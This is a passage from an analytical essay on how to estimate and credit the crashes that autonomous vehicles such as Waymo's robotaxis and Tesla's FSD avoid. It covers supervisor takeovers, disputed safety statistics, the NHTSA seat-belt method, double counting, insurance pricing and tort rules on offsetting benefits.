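The operators evidently prevented most of the angled contacts but could do little about being hit from behind. Anyone looking only at the real contacts would have thought that being rear-ended was the fleet's main problem. The simulated contacts were also more serious. Thirteen of the 29 had at least a 10% chance of causing a minor injury, compared with four of the 18 real ones.

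One of the real contacts happened in driverless operation, leaving 19 with operators on board, or 3.1 per million miles. Without the operators' interventions, the fleet would have had 46, or 7.5 per million. The operators get credit for the 27 averted contacts, which also count against the system because it would not have avoided them alone. A company can't use the lower rate as evidence of how its cars would perform with nobody behind the wheel.

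Attributing the contacts to the system doesn't mean it was to blame. In one of the simulated crashes, a driver was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The software braked to a complete stop, and the other car hit the Waymo at 29 mph. An ordinary driver might have been hit too. The operators had good driving records and training in defensive driving, and they could watch the road without steering or navigating, so *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* warns against treating them as typical human drivers.

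The replay also can't capture the crashes that the system avoided but an operator driving alone would have had. If the system noticed a cyclist whom the operator had missed, nobody took over, so there was nothing to replay.

Raw counts of takeovers are much less informative than replays. More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact, which implies over 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles. Most had nothing to do with safety. The simulation also has errors, partly because it models only one response by other road users to each situation. The results also describe software from 2019, and Waymo's driverless cars have since had far fewer intersection crashes than human drivers.

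### When the supervisor never leaves

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible. It is a Level 2 system, so it does not count as an automated driving system, as Waymo's does. When a car using FSD avoids a crash, both the driver and the software may have contributed.

Very different systems could have the same joint record. Suppose that drivers alone would crash in 100 of 10,000 dangerous encounters:

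| Crashes in 10,000 encounters | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Without a supervisor | 150 | 40 |
| Prevented by the supervisor | 120 | 10 |
| Recorded | 30 | 30 |

Both systems have 70% fewer crashes than human drivers alone. Without the supervisor, System A would have 50% more crashes than human drivers, and System B would have 60% fewer. A buyer or regulator can't tell from the total of 30 crashes which system is in the car.

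The newest North American figures in IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site in July, compare FSD with Teslas that people drove manually with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking:

| Miles per collision | With FSD | Manual driving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 5.5 million | 2.2 million | 2.5 |
| Minor | 1.6 million | 717,000 | 2.2 |

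A major collision is generally one that sets off an airbag or similar device. In February, Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, the count behind an earlier version of these figures. At the manual rate there would have been about 2,000, so the method used for Waymo would give 1,170 avoided. But those would be crashes avoided by drivers and FSD together, compared with Tesla drivers not using FSD.

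The European record is much shorter. In July, Tesla reported that driving with FSD was 5.2 times as safe as manual driving, based on 65 million kilometres in five countries. By late August, the distance had grown to 102 million kilometres and the ratio had fallen to 4.1, according to EVwire. The July figures included six collisions off the motorway, where the ratio was 2.8. With so few collisions, chance alone gives that ratio a range of about 1.3 to 7.6.

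Tesla also offers near misses as evidence. Its *Article 39*, a dashboard the company prepared to support European approval, reports that emergency braking activated 74–84% less often with FSD than in manual driving on North American roads. Tesla takes this to mean that FSD gets into fewer imminent collisions. But minor collisions were only 48–59% less frequent, so cars using FSD had 1.5 to 3.2 times as many minor collisions per emergency braking activation as manually driven cars.

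Near misses fell by more than crashes did, possibly because supervising drivers stepped in before the emergency braking did, because the cars failed to detect some hazards, or because someone else hit the Tesla in many of the remaining collisions. Anyone who assumed the same number of crashes per near miss for both groups would therefore overestimate how many crashes FSD prevented.

### Disputes over Tesla's comparison

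Tesla's most impressive safety ratios compare FSD with the average American vehicle. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critical newsletter article, quotes Tesla's current claim as nine times fewer major collisions. The average vehicle is more than 12 years old and lacks many safety features. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calculated from Tesla's highway figures in November 2025 that cars using FSD went 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the average vehicle, but only 1.8 times as far as manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

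That comparison also counts different kinds of crashes. Tesla takes its national rate from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one vehicle needed a tow, but it counts its own crashes mainly by airbag deployment. Airbags don't deploy in many cars that are towed, so the human rate includes milder crashes. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one.

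That comparison avoids the problems of vehicle age and crash definition, but people choose when to switch FSD on. In 2025, 63% of FSD miles in North America were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. In Tesla's figures, the rate of major collisions is about three times as high off the highway. The difference in roads alone would therefore make the FSD rate about 17% lower, and allowing for it would reduce the July ratio from 2.5 to about 2.1. When Tesla compares similar roads, it finds 69% fewer major collisions on arterial roads and 40% fewer on local streets. It acknowledges that it can't control for weather, traffic or time of day across the fleet, and that the results are not causal estimates.

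Koopman suspects that FSD drives the easier miles even on similar roads. If the system switches off in sun glare, for example, the driver has to handle the dangerous stretch, and a crash there may count against manual driving. He thinks a fair comparison could favour either side and that the published data support no useful conclusion.

The rule for deciding who was driving matters for the same reason. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active within five seconds of impact, whereas the federal reporting window is 30 seconds. In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Markey and Blumenthal argue that dangerous behaviour by the system can force a driver to take over moments before a crash. If a driver took over after a bad manoeuvre and crashed six seconds later, Tesla would classify the crash as manual driving.

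A longer window would attribute more driver-caused crashes to the system, and even a short one can attribute some. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a Tesla that left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a person inside a house. The driver had engaged FSD but had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. A joint crash rate would count this collision against FSD, although the evidence so far indicates that the driver caused it. Excluding every crash with a human override would be no better, because it would also exclude crashes in which the driver intervened because the system was failing.

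Some serious crashes may be missing from Tesla's count. Its cars report collisions over a data link that a violent impact can destroy, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. Outsiders can't easily fill the gap because Tesla redacts details in its federal reports. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe how those redactions limit what the public can learn.

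*Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters review in which researchers criticised figures that Tesla had shown to officials in Sweden and the Netherlands. *Tesla's FSD '32,000 lives saved' claim challenged by experts* (The News International, 2026) covers similar criticism. The 32,000 makes sense only as a projection to far more driving than FSD has done, and can't be a count of deaths already prevented. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have only about 220 involvements in fatal crashes over 10 billion miles, and fewer separate crashes, because some involve more than one vehicle.

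### Separating the driver's contribution from the system's

Miles driven without a supervisor are the most direct evidence of what a system can do alone. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles driven by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. But Electrek pointed out that every one of those cars carried a safety monitor who could intervene, so the cars might have done worse alone.

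Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes over nearly 2 million miles through September, or about one every 83,000 miles. The cars appear to have crashed less often without the monitors, but the monitors probably hadn't been causing crashes. The software, streets and hours of operation probably changed too, so comparing the two periods doesn't isolate the monitors' effect.

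The driverless record is also too short to show much about serious crashes. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reports Tesla's July claim. A manually driven Tesla would be expected to have only 0.17 major collisions over 380,000 miles. Tesla must also be excluding minor crashes from "notable" incidents, since Motorhead finds three driverless crashes a month from May to July in the federal data.

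Even these miles include some human driving. In five of the robotaxi crashes, a remote operator was steering the car, yet Tesla reported its system as engaged. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself. The operator's mistake caused the collision in those cases, but the operator was driving because the system had failed to continue.

For cars that owners supervise, takeovers are the most important missing data. Nedelea (2025) notes in *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* that Tesla doesn't publish how often its system disengages or how often drivers intervene to avoid a hazard. The senators want NHTSA to collect mileage, road type, driving conditions and incidents such as sudden stops. These data would make crash rates easier to compare, but would not show how many crashes drivers had prevented by intervening.

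Tesla could estimate how many crashes drivers prevented by taking over by replaying a random sample of takeovers, as Waymo did. It could then publish the simulated crashes alongside the real ones. The sample would have to include takeovers that happened long before any impact would have occurred. Each replay should use several plausible reactions from other road users to give a probability of a crash. Publishing where drivers were looking, which Tesla's cabin camera already monitors, would also help. The more a system depends on an alert supervisor, the more its crash rate should rise when the supervisor is distracted.

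An experiment could remove the effect of people choosing when to use FSD, which replays can't do. Tesla could make the system available to volunteers in randomly chosen weeks and count all their crashes, whether or not FSD was on. Suppose the volunteers used FSD for half their miles and it reduced major collisions on those miles by 60%, so that their overall rate fell by 30%. Over 550 million miles with access to FSD and another 550 million without it, there would be about 175 major collisions with access and 250 without, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. Tesla owners drove almost 2 billion miles with FSD in North America in 2025, so the company could run an experiment of this size. It would measure what the driver and the system achieve together, and the takeover replays would then show how much of that depended on the driver.

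## Keeping an account of prevented harm

An estimate of avoided crashes becomes a credit when someone adds it to other estimates or sets it against the harm a technology has caused. The US government has estimated the lives saved by safety measures every year since 1975. Its figures for seat belts are the best-known precedent for the kind of account driverless cars would need.

### The seat-belt precedent

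A crash that everyone survives does not appear in the federal database of fatal crashes, even if a belt saved someone's life. Glassbrenner, who worked on NHTSA's method, writes that lives saved "cannot simply be counted". The agency instead infers how many people survived because of their belts from how many died wearing them. NHTSA's *Lives Saved FAQs* (2009) gives the formula:

lives saved = deaths of belted occupants × e ÷ (1 − e)

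Here e is a seat belt's effectiveness, the fraction by which it reduces the risk of death in a potentially fatal crash. If e is 0.45, belts save 45 of every 100 people who would otherwise have died, and the other 55 die. So if 1,000 people died wearing belts, about 1,818 (1,000 ÷ 0.55) would have died without them, and belts saved about 818.

NHTSA makes this calculation separately for each type of vehicle, seat and belt, then adds up the results. In 2007, for example, 760 belted drivers died in cars without frontal air bags. Belt effectiveness for these drivers is 48%, which implies that belts saved 702 lives. Effectiveness ranges from 19% for a lap belt in the middle front seat of a car to 73% for a lap and shoulder belt in an outer rear seat of a light truck or van.

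NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019) estimates that seat belts saved 14,955 lives that year and would have saved another 2,549 if everyone had worn one. NHTSA's *Occupant Protection in Passenger Vehicles* (2025) puts the effectiveness of front-seat belts at 45% in cars and 60% in light trucks. It reports 10,816 restrained occupants killed in 2023 but gives no total for lives saved. Applying the two percentages to the deaths in each type of vehicle gives about 12,500 lives saved, though this treats every seat as a front seat and includes children in car seats.

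The result is sensitive to e. For 1,000 belted deaths, an effectiveness of 40% implies 667 lives saved and 50% implies 1,000. Researchers estimate e by comparing belted and unbelted people in similar fatal crashes, but some unbelted survivors are recorded as belted, which makes belts look more effective than they are. NHTSA has corrected for this since the 1980s. Event data recorders could provide better evidence, but the agency does not yet have recorder data from enough fatal crashes to make a new estimate.

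The same formula works for driverless cars. With Waymo's 182 injury crashes and a reduction of 82.12%, it gives about 836 avoided crashes, which matches the published 841 apart from rounding. This isn't an independent check, because Waymo's percentage comes from the same 182 crashes, whereas the effectiveness of seat belts comes from a separate comparison.

Totals of this kind also depend on how much people drive. Kahane's NHTSA report *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015) estimates that these technologies saved 30,312 lives in 2007 but only 26,098 in 2011. They prevented a larger share of potential deaths among vehicle occupants in 2011 (55%, up from 51%), but people drove less, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. A driverless fleet can likewise raise its total of avoided crashes just by driving farther, even if the extra miles replace no human driving.

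### Miles that replace no human driving

Displacement is the extent to which a driverless mile replaces one that a human would have driven. Waymo's total treats every mile as a replacement. If a third of its 271.3 million miles replaced none, human drivers would have had about 682 injury crashes on the miles replaced, instead of 1,023. Waymo's 182 crashes would all still count, so the number avoided would fall from 841 to 500. The third is only an illustration, but the calculation applies to any fleet:

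net avoided crashes = (benchmark rate × human miles replaced) − crashes on all driverless miles

Suppose a robotaxi drives 3 miles empty to collect a passenger, then carries the passenger 5 miles. At Waymo's overall rate, a million such trips would produce about 5.4 injury crashes. The number of injury crashes the trips would prevent depends on how the passengers would otherwise have travelled.

| Alternative to the robotaxi | Human miles replaced per trip | Crashes on those miles, per million trips | Net crashes avoided |
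|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven ride-hailing, with the same empty approach | 8 | 30.2 | 24.8 |
| Passenger's own car | 5 | 18.9 | 13.5 |
| A bus that runs anyway, or no trip | 0 | 0 | −5.4 |

The usual method would credit the fleet with 24.8 avoided crashes in all three cases. Waymo describes its service as comparable to human ride-hailing, the most favourable case in the table. It also cites studies in which shared autonomous vehicles reduce total mileage. But a fleet that carries one party at a time and drives empty between trips will reduce mileage only if its passengers travel less overall, for example after giving up their own cars, or if it drives fewer empty miles than the service it replaces.

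Teoh and colleagues suggest studying how vehicle miles relate to passenger miles for robotaxis and human-driven ride-hailing. Separate figures for miles driven with and without passengers are not available for Waymo or for human drivers. A company could publish its empty miles and ask a random sample of passengers whether they would have made the trip anyway and, if so, how.

Empty vehicles also lower the injury counts. In the IIHS study, 25 of the 31 police-reportable crashes involving an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 involving an occupied one. If the crashes of empty cars had involved injuries as often as those of occupied ones, about 29 of the 64 crashes would have involved an injury or possible injury, instead of 21. Kept in the same proportion, Waymo's 182 injury crashes would rise to about 252, and the number avoided would fall to about 771.

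Whether that adjustment is fair depends on what the empty robotaxi replaces. If it replaces a ride-hailing driver on the way to a pickup, one fewer person is exposed to injury, which is a real benefit, but if it replaces nothing, it only adds a hazard for other people. Teoh and colleagues similarly warn that extra robotaxi traffic could leave the benefit "reduced or reversed".

### How much extra traffic would cancel the benefit

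Waymo says on its site that it would have to increase total driving by over 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. Its own crash rates imply a higher limit of about 463%. At those rates, human drivers would have 377 injury crashes over 100 million miles. Robotaxis that took over all those miles would have 67, or 310 fewer, so they could drive another 463 million miles before the total returned to 377.

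If humans did the extra driving, only about 82 million more miles would bring the total back to 377. Waymo's 80% therefore appears to be based on the human crash rate for the added miles, which is too cautious an assumption for a complete switch to robotaxis.

For a small fleet, however, a limit based on total traffic can be misleading. If robotaxis replaced 1% of a city's human mileage, adding just 4.6% to the city's traffic would cancel their benefit. A limit based on the fleet's own miles is clearer. The benefit disappears when about 82% of those miles replace no human driving.

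That limit is lower for some types of crash. Waymo's rate of front-to-rear injury crashes is only 48% below the benchmark, so if more than 48% of its miles were extra, it would have more of these crashes than the human drivers it replaced. If a third of its miles were extra, it would have avoided about 25 front-to-rear crashes instead of 81.

These calculations assume that adding robotaxis doesn't change how often other road users crash with one another. More traffic could create more conflicts, or it could slow everyone down and make crashes less severe. An account based only on a company's own crashes would miss either effect.

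### Several claims to the same crash

Preventing a collision between two cars avoids one crash but two crash involvements. Waymo counts only its own vehicles' involvements, so its total is close to the number of crashes avoided as long as most other cars belong to someone else. If a prevented collision would have involved cars from two fleets, both operators may count it, so adding their totals can count the same crash twice.

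The error could be very large. If driverless fleets had done all the driving in the United States in 2022 and avoided 82% of that year's 10.5 million police-reported involvements, their accounts would have shown 8.6 million prevented crashes, more than the 5.9 million crashes that happened. Giving each vehicle in a two-car crash half the credit would correct the error.

The overlaps aren't easy to find in federal data. Two minor sideswipes in April and May 2023 each involved two Cruise vehicles. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA's incident identifier to apply to the whole crash, not to each company or vehicle separately.

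Other safety measures may also deserve credit for preventing the same crash. Suppose human drivers would have 100 crashes a year at a junction. A protected left-turn signal alone would prevent 50 of them, and driverless cars alone would prevent 60. Together they would prevent 80. Only the signal would have prevented 20 of those 80, only the driverless cars would have prevented 30, and either would have prevented the other 30.

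| Rule | Signal | Driverless cars | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Equal shares of the overlap | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Marginal contribution | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Order of introduction, signal first | 50 | 30 | 80 |

Giving each measure full credit counts the overlap twice. Marginal contribution is the number of crashes that would return if the city removed one measure and kept the other, so it leaves out the overlap. Equal shares, which here are the same as Shapley shares, split the overlap evenly between the two measures. Crediting by order of introduction gives the overlap to whichever measure came first.

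The best rule depends on what the account is for. A city deciding whether to keep the signal should use the signal's marginal contribution of 20 prevented crashes, because that is how many more crashes the city would have without it. In a national account of all prevented crashes, the shares must add up to the total of 80.

Waymo's figure of 841 is closest to a marginal contribution, because the human drivers in the benchmark already use the same streets and many have automatic braking. Adding it to other marginal contributions usually gives too low a total. The total could be too high, though, if two measures work only in combination, such as a roadside transmitter and the braking system it triggers. Removing either would lose the whole benefit, so the total would count that benefit twice.

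An example from Kahane's work shows how much these choices matter. In it, 1,000 drivers die in frontal crashes in cars with 1960 technology. If safety devices are credited in the order carmakers introduced them, energy-absorbing steering columns would have saved 121 of these drivers, seat belts another 369 and air bags another 129, for a total of 619. If air bags come first and each device keeps the same percentage effect, the total is still 619, but air bags get credit for 253 lives instead of 129, belts for 314 and steering columns for 52.

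There are also two estimates of the lives that seat belts saved in 2012. NHTSA's official figure is 12,174, the number of additional deaths if nobody had worn a belt but vehicles had otherwise stayed the same. Kahane's figure is higher, at 15,485, because his calculation removes all the safety technologies from the vehicles and then divides the lives saved among them. Without stability control, for instance, more cars would crash and belts would save more lives. He cautions that his figure does not replace the official one and is mainly useful for comparing technologies within his study.

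Credit for a safety technology can also be divided between regulators and manufacturers. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) examines technologies covered by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards from 1968 to 2019. It attributes 63% of the benefits to the federal requirements and 37% to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily.

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths over the same period. That number probably includes deaths prevented by the voluntary equipment, since Kahane's total, which does include them, had already reached 613,501 by 2012. If the prevented deaths split between the requirements and the voluntary equipment in the same proportion as the benefits, the requirements prevented about 540,000.

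### A baseline that moves

A fleet will avoid fewer crashes per mile if human drivers become safer. Kahane calculates that deaths per mile among car and light-truck occupants fell by 81% from 1960 to 2012. Improvements to vehicles, including greater use of seat belts, reduced the risk by 56%. Everything else, such as better roads, less drunk driving, better medical care and changes in who drives, reduced the remaining risk by 57%. A vehicle that was average in 2012 would therefore seem to prevent 81% of deaths if an analyst compared it with the vehicles and drivers of 1960.

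The choice of year can matter even over short periods. NHTSA put the national death rate at 1.37 per 100 million miles in 2021. By 2024, it had fallen to 1.20, according to Autobody News' *U.S. Traffic Fatalities Drop Below 40,000 for First Time Since 2020*. Applying the 2021 rate to miles driven in 2024 would overstate the expected deaths by 14%. Local rates can move the other way. In the IIHS data for Phoenix, human drivers' rate of involvement in police-reported crashes rose from 4.21 per million miles in 2022 to 5.55 in 2024.

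Automatic emergency braking is one reason to expect human-driven cars to crash less in the future. Waymo cites an estimate that the technology prevents about half of rear-end crashes, and that these make up about a quarter of all crashes. If no human-driven cars had it and then all of them got it, crashes would fall by about an eighth. The same reduction in Waymo's injury benchmark would lower the expected crashes from 1,023 to about 895 and the avoided crashes from 841 to about 713.

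That reduction is an upper limit for automatic braking, because many cars already have it and it would also keep some drivers from hitting Waymos. If it prevented half of the roughly 78 injury crashes in which another vehicle struck a Waymo from behind, the total number of crashes Waymo avoided would be about 752. The insurance comparison with newer cars already reflects some of this improvement.

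A fleet's credit also falls by a larger percentage than the benchmark does. If the benchmark fell by half, from 3.77 to about 1.89 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate stayed at 0.67, the crashes avoided per million miles would fall from 3.10 to 1.22, or by 61%. A company that multiplies today's credit by the miles it hopes to drive in 2040 assumes that human-driven cars won't improve.

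A large fleet would also lower the human crash rate used as its benchmark, because many of the crashes it avoids would have involved human drivers. If it also carried people who would otherwise have driven drunk or tired, the remaining human drivers would be safer on average. Comparing the fleet with human drivers after these changes would understate its benefit. Analysts could look for this effect by tracking crash rates in similar cities without robotaxis.

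The sensible approach is to compare each year's autonomous miles with human driving in that year, and to keep past credit when human drivers later improve. A crash avoided in 2024 remains avoided even if better brakes would have prevented it in 2034. Simons and colleagues similarly treat each calendar year as a separate "slice in time".

### What an auditable account would contain

An auditor would need enough information to recalculate the total and to test the assumptions behind it.

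| Entry | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Distance | Driverless miles by month, place and road type, with empty miles shown separately |
| Displacement | An estimate of the human miles replaced, with a range and the evidence for it |
| Benchmark | The human crash rate, its year and area, and the effect of each correction |
| Crashes that happened | One record per crash, with the worst injury and who or what was driving just before impact |
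| Harm caused | Every crash to which the system contributed, including those without contact, and any injuries it made worse |
| Avoided crashes | A net figure for each level of severity, with a range and the rule for sharing credit |
| Restatements | Earlier totals recalculated after any change of method |

Waymo's public downloads already cover enough of this for an outsider to reproduce the figure of 841. But checking whether 841 is the right number to credit would also require evidence on displacement and empty miles.

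Federal reports should supply some of the missing information. Teoh and colleagues want the reports to state whether the automated system, a person in the car or a remote operator was in control just before impact. They also want NHTSA to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance, in which a person advises the system without controlling the vehicle. Without these details, an auditor can't tell whether to record a crash under the system's driving or a person's.

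Restating earlier totals matters because a company's credit can grow without any change in its driving. When Waymo adjusted its benchmark for location in 2024, the expected number of injury crashes rose by 29%. Readers can compare totals from before and after the change only if both are calculated the same way.

Severity levels should also stay separate, because a single total in money depends on what the valuation includes. Simons and colleagues put the benefits of 52 years of safety technology at $17.3 trillion when they included lost quality of life, and at $3.7 trillion when they counted only economic costs such as medical care and lost work. Both totals covered the same prevented deaths and injuries. Simons and colleagues also included the cost of the equipment and the extra fuel needed to carry its weight, about $1 trillion.

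The harm a system causes needs its own entry because a net total can hide it. For example, the IIHS study implies that 128 crashes were avoided. That figure already accounts for the 64 crashes that happened, including ten in which Waymo's system was, or may have been, the primary contributor. An auditor shouldn't subtract those ten again, but should be able to look up each one.

This entry should also cover crashes that the rate comparison has to leave out. It should include the chain-reaction crash in Denver, even if none of the three human-driven vehicles touched the Waymo, and give the police finding and the reason the Waymo stopped. It should record the dragging separately from the first impact in the Cruise crash in San Francisco.

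## Whether insurers, courts and the public give credit

An insurer can reward a company for preventing crashes without knowing which crashes it prevented, because fewer crashes mean fewer claims to pay. Courts, regulators and the public mostly respond to crashes that happen, so they give less weight to the crashes a fleet avoids.

### Premiums as credit

Insurers set premiums to cover the claims they expect, plus expenses and profit. Suppose drivers in a city produce three property damage claims per million miles, at $6,000 each, and one injury claim per million miles, at $30,000. Claims then cost $48,000 per million miles, or $576 a year for someone who drives 12,000 miles. If expenses and profit add $190, the premium is $766.

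An automated system with 80% fewer claims of both kinds would cost the insurer about $115 a year in claims. Adding the same $190 would bring the premium to $305. The insurer would in effect be crediting the system with $461 of prevented harm. The premium would fall by only 60%, because the insurer's expenses don't fall with the crash rate.

The saving goes to whoever pays for the insurance. A robotaxi company that buys cover or pays its own claims keeps the saving. When a private owner pays, the manufacturer benefits only if cheaper insurance makes the car easier to sell.

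Liability premiums also don't reflect the avoided crashes that would have been other drivers' fault, because those savings go largely to the other drivers' insurers. Collision premiums can reflect some of the savings, but expensive sensors raise repair costs and can cancel the gain. If a car crashes half as often but each repair costs twice as much, the insurer expects to pay the same as before.

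### Cheaper automated miles

A few drivers can already buy insurance that costs less when driving software is engaged. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) reported in January that Lemonade, an American insurer, would charge about 50% less per mile when customers used Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). According to Coverager's *Lemonade launches Autonomous Car Insurance*, the insurance would launch in Arizona on January 26 and in Oregon a month later.

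Customers in these states pay a base rate plus a few cents per mile, according to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026*. Suppose the base rate is $40 a month and the mileage rate is 6 cents. Someone who drives 1,000 miles in a month pays $100. If FSD drives 600 of those miles at half the mileage rate, the bill falls by only 18%, to $82.

The size of the discount is plausible. After a rough adjustment for road type, Tesla's July figures imply about 52% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in manual driving. Part of that difference may arise because drivers use FSD on easier miles, but an insurer only has to predict which miles will produce fewer claims, not explain why.

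An insurer that discounts FSD miles could lose money if drivers use FSD mostly on easier roads. Suppose FSD makes no difference to safety, but a driver uses it for 600 easy miles a month, which cost the insurer 3 cents each in claims, and drives 400 difficult miles manually, which cost 10.5 cents each. The average is still 6 cents a mile, so claims cost $60 a month. If the insurer charges 3 cents for each FSD mile and 6 cents for each manual mile, it collects only $42. To break even, it would have to raise the price of manual miles, and the customer would then save nothing.

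Jimenez-Sanchez (2026) reports in *Lemonade partners with Tesla to launch autonomous car insurance* that Tesla gave Lemonade access to data for the product, and that Lemonade expects to cut its rates further as Tesla updates the software. Several years of claims would be better evidence than the introductory price, especially if Lemonade published its losses on manual and FSD miles separately.

### Why courts don't subtract the people saved

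When a person hurt by a driverless car sues, the company usually can't reduce the damages by pointing to injuries it prevented elsewhere. Porat and Posner (2014), in *Offsetting Benefits*, give the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian while rushing a passenger with a heart attack to hospital. The driver saves the passenger's life, but no legal rule allows the driver to deduct that benefit from the damages owed to the pedestrian. Similarly, if a drug unexpectedly harms one group of patients and helps another, a court is unlikely to reduce the damages owed to the first group.

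American courts are more willing to deduct a benefit when it goes to the person who was harmed. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of case law, allows a deduction if the wrongful act benefited the same interest it damaged. A surgeon who operates without permission and causes pain may get credit for pain the operation prevented. But someone who injures a traveller by knocking him down, making him miss a ship that later sinks, still owes full damages for the injury.

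Porat and Posner think courts should deduct benefits more often, but only when the benefit is a real gain to society rather than a transfer from someone else, and when the wrongful act made that benefit more likely. They think courts should also consider whether they can measure the benefit and whether deducting it would make people less careful.

The condition about the wrongful act rules out many claims for credit that driverless-car companies might make. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and then dragged her while pulling over. Even if Cruise's fleet had prevented many injuries elsewhere, the software error that led to the dragging had not helped prevent them. A company would have a better case if the same feature caused one injury and prevented others, as when a car brakes hard for a possible pedestrian and the driver behind hits it.

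Courts do consider effects on other people when deciding whether someone was negligent. Porat and Posner cite a 1940 New Hampshire case in which a telephone customer suffered from a loud noise on the line. The noise came from a precaution the telephone company had taken to protect bystanders from electrocution, and the court found that the company had not been negligent. Had it found negligence, the company would probably have had to pay in full, with no credit for protecting bystanders.

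### Where a fleet's record can enter a lawsuit

One common test of negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, sets out Judge Learned Hand's version, in which a defendant is negligent if

cost of precaution < probability of injury × size of injury

If a software change would cost $2 million and prevent five injuries valued at $300,000 each, its expected benefit is $1.5 million, so leaving the software unchanged isn't negligent under this test. If negligence is the only claim available, the five injured people receive nothing. Weil objects that it is unfair to leave victims to bear such "reasonable" risks.

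Courts make a similar comparison, called a risk-utility test, in many design-defect cases. The claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Suppose a more sensitive braking system would prevent ten pedestrian injuries a year but add four injuries to people in cars behind. If the injuries are equally serious, the more sensitive system would prevent a net six injuries a year, and a pedestrian hit by a car with the less sensitive system has a good argument that its design was defective.

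The company could truthfully reply that its cars have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But the dispute is about two designs of driverless car, and that record doesn't justify using the worse braking system if the cars would also have a large advantage over human drivers with the better one. Marchant (2012) identified the weight courts would give to overall comparative safety as one of the main uncertainties about manufacturers' liability.

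Under one proposed rule, a manufacturer would satisfy its duty to design a reasonably safe driving system if testing before sale showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. The manufacturer would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, and could do so by disclosing the vehicle's annual insurance premium. It would still be liable for faulty hardware, programming errors, hacking and designs that treated bystanders worse than customers.

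The argument for this rule is that a single operating system drives every car in the fleet, so the fleet's results are better evidence of the system's quality than one crash. The rule would also make liability easier to predict. But it would leave some victims without compensation from the manufacturer, and a company could pass the threshold while neglecting an easy improvement. Gathering enough evidence before sale is also hard. A fleet with half the human rate of fatal crashes in the IIHS data would average only one in about 90 million miles, so testing would have to rely on simulations and less serious crashes.

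### Porat's proposal to reduce damages

In *Offsetting risks*, Porat (2007) proposed that courts reduce damages when a negligent choice creates one risk and lowers another. For example, suppose a company chooses software that makes its cars brake too readily. Compared with a better version, the software adds $500,000 a year in expected injuries to people in cars behind but prevents $400,000 in expected injuries to pedestrians, leaving society $100,000 a year worse off.

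If ten people in cars behind each suffer $50,000 in injuries, the company pays $500,000 under ordinary negligence law, five times the net harm of its mistaken choice. Under Porat's rule it would pay each of them $10,000, and the $100,000 total would equal the net harm.

The difference matters more because courts and companies make mistakes. If they didn't, a company could avoid liability altogether by taking reasonable care, but companies know that a court may wrongly find them negligent. Porat (2011), in *Misalignments in Tort Law*, argues that excessive damages encourage doctors to practise defensive medicine. A doctor may choose a caesarean even when a vaginal delivery would be better for the patient, because harm from a caesarean is harder for patients to prove. A driverless-car company might likewise prefer a design whose crashes look like other drivers' fault, even if it causes more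 injuries.

The obvious objection is that someone with a $50,000 injury would receive only $10,000. Porat would have social or private insurance cover the rest, but the victim might not have any. Many legal theorists also believe in corrective justice, the principle that a wrongdoer should repair the harm done to the particular victim. On this view, the benefit to pedestrians does not affect what the company owes the injured driver.

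Shmueli's *Offsetting Risks in Tort Law* (2009) raises practical as well as theoretical difficulties. In the braking case, a court would have to estimate how many pedestrian injuries the worse software prevented, probably from the company's own simulations. *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments* (2012), a published reply to Porat, questions whether this kind of analysis helps explain tort law at all.

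Porat suggests, as a compromise, that courts offset risks only when both fall on the same person, such as a patient choosing between two treatments. That patient can expect to benefit from better medical decisions, whereas a pedestrian has no such reason to accept lower damages to make a car's passengers safer. The compromise would exclude most cases in which a driverless car protects one road user and hurts another.

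Porat's rule would also not necessarily credit a company for every crash it avoids, because the offset covers only risks that would have increased if the company had taken proper care. If Waymo could fix a fault without losing any of its safety advantage over human drivers, that advantage would not reduce the damages for a crash the fault caused.

### Paying companies for harm they prevent

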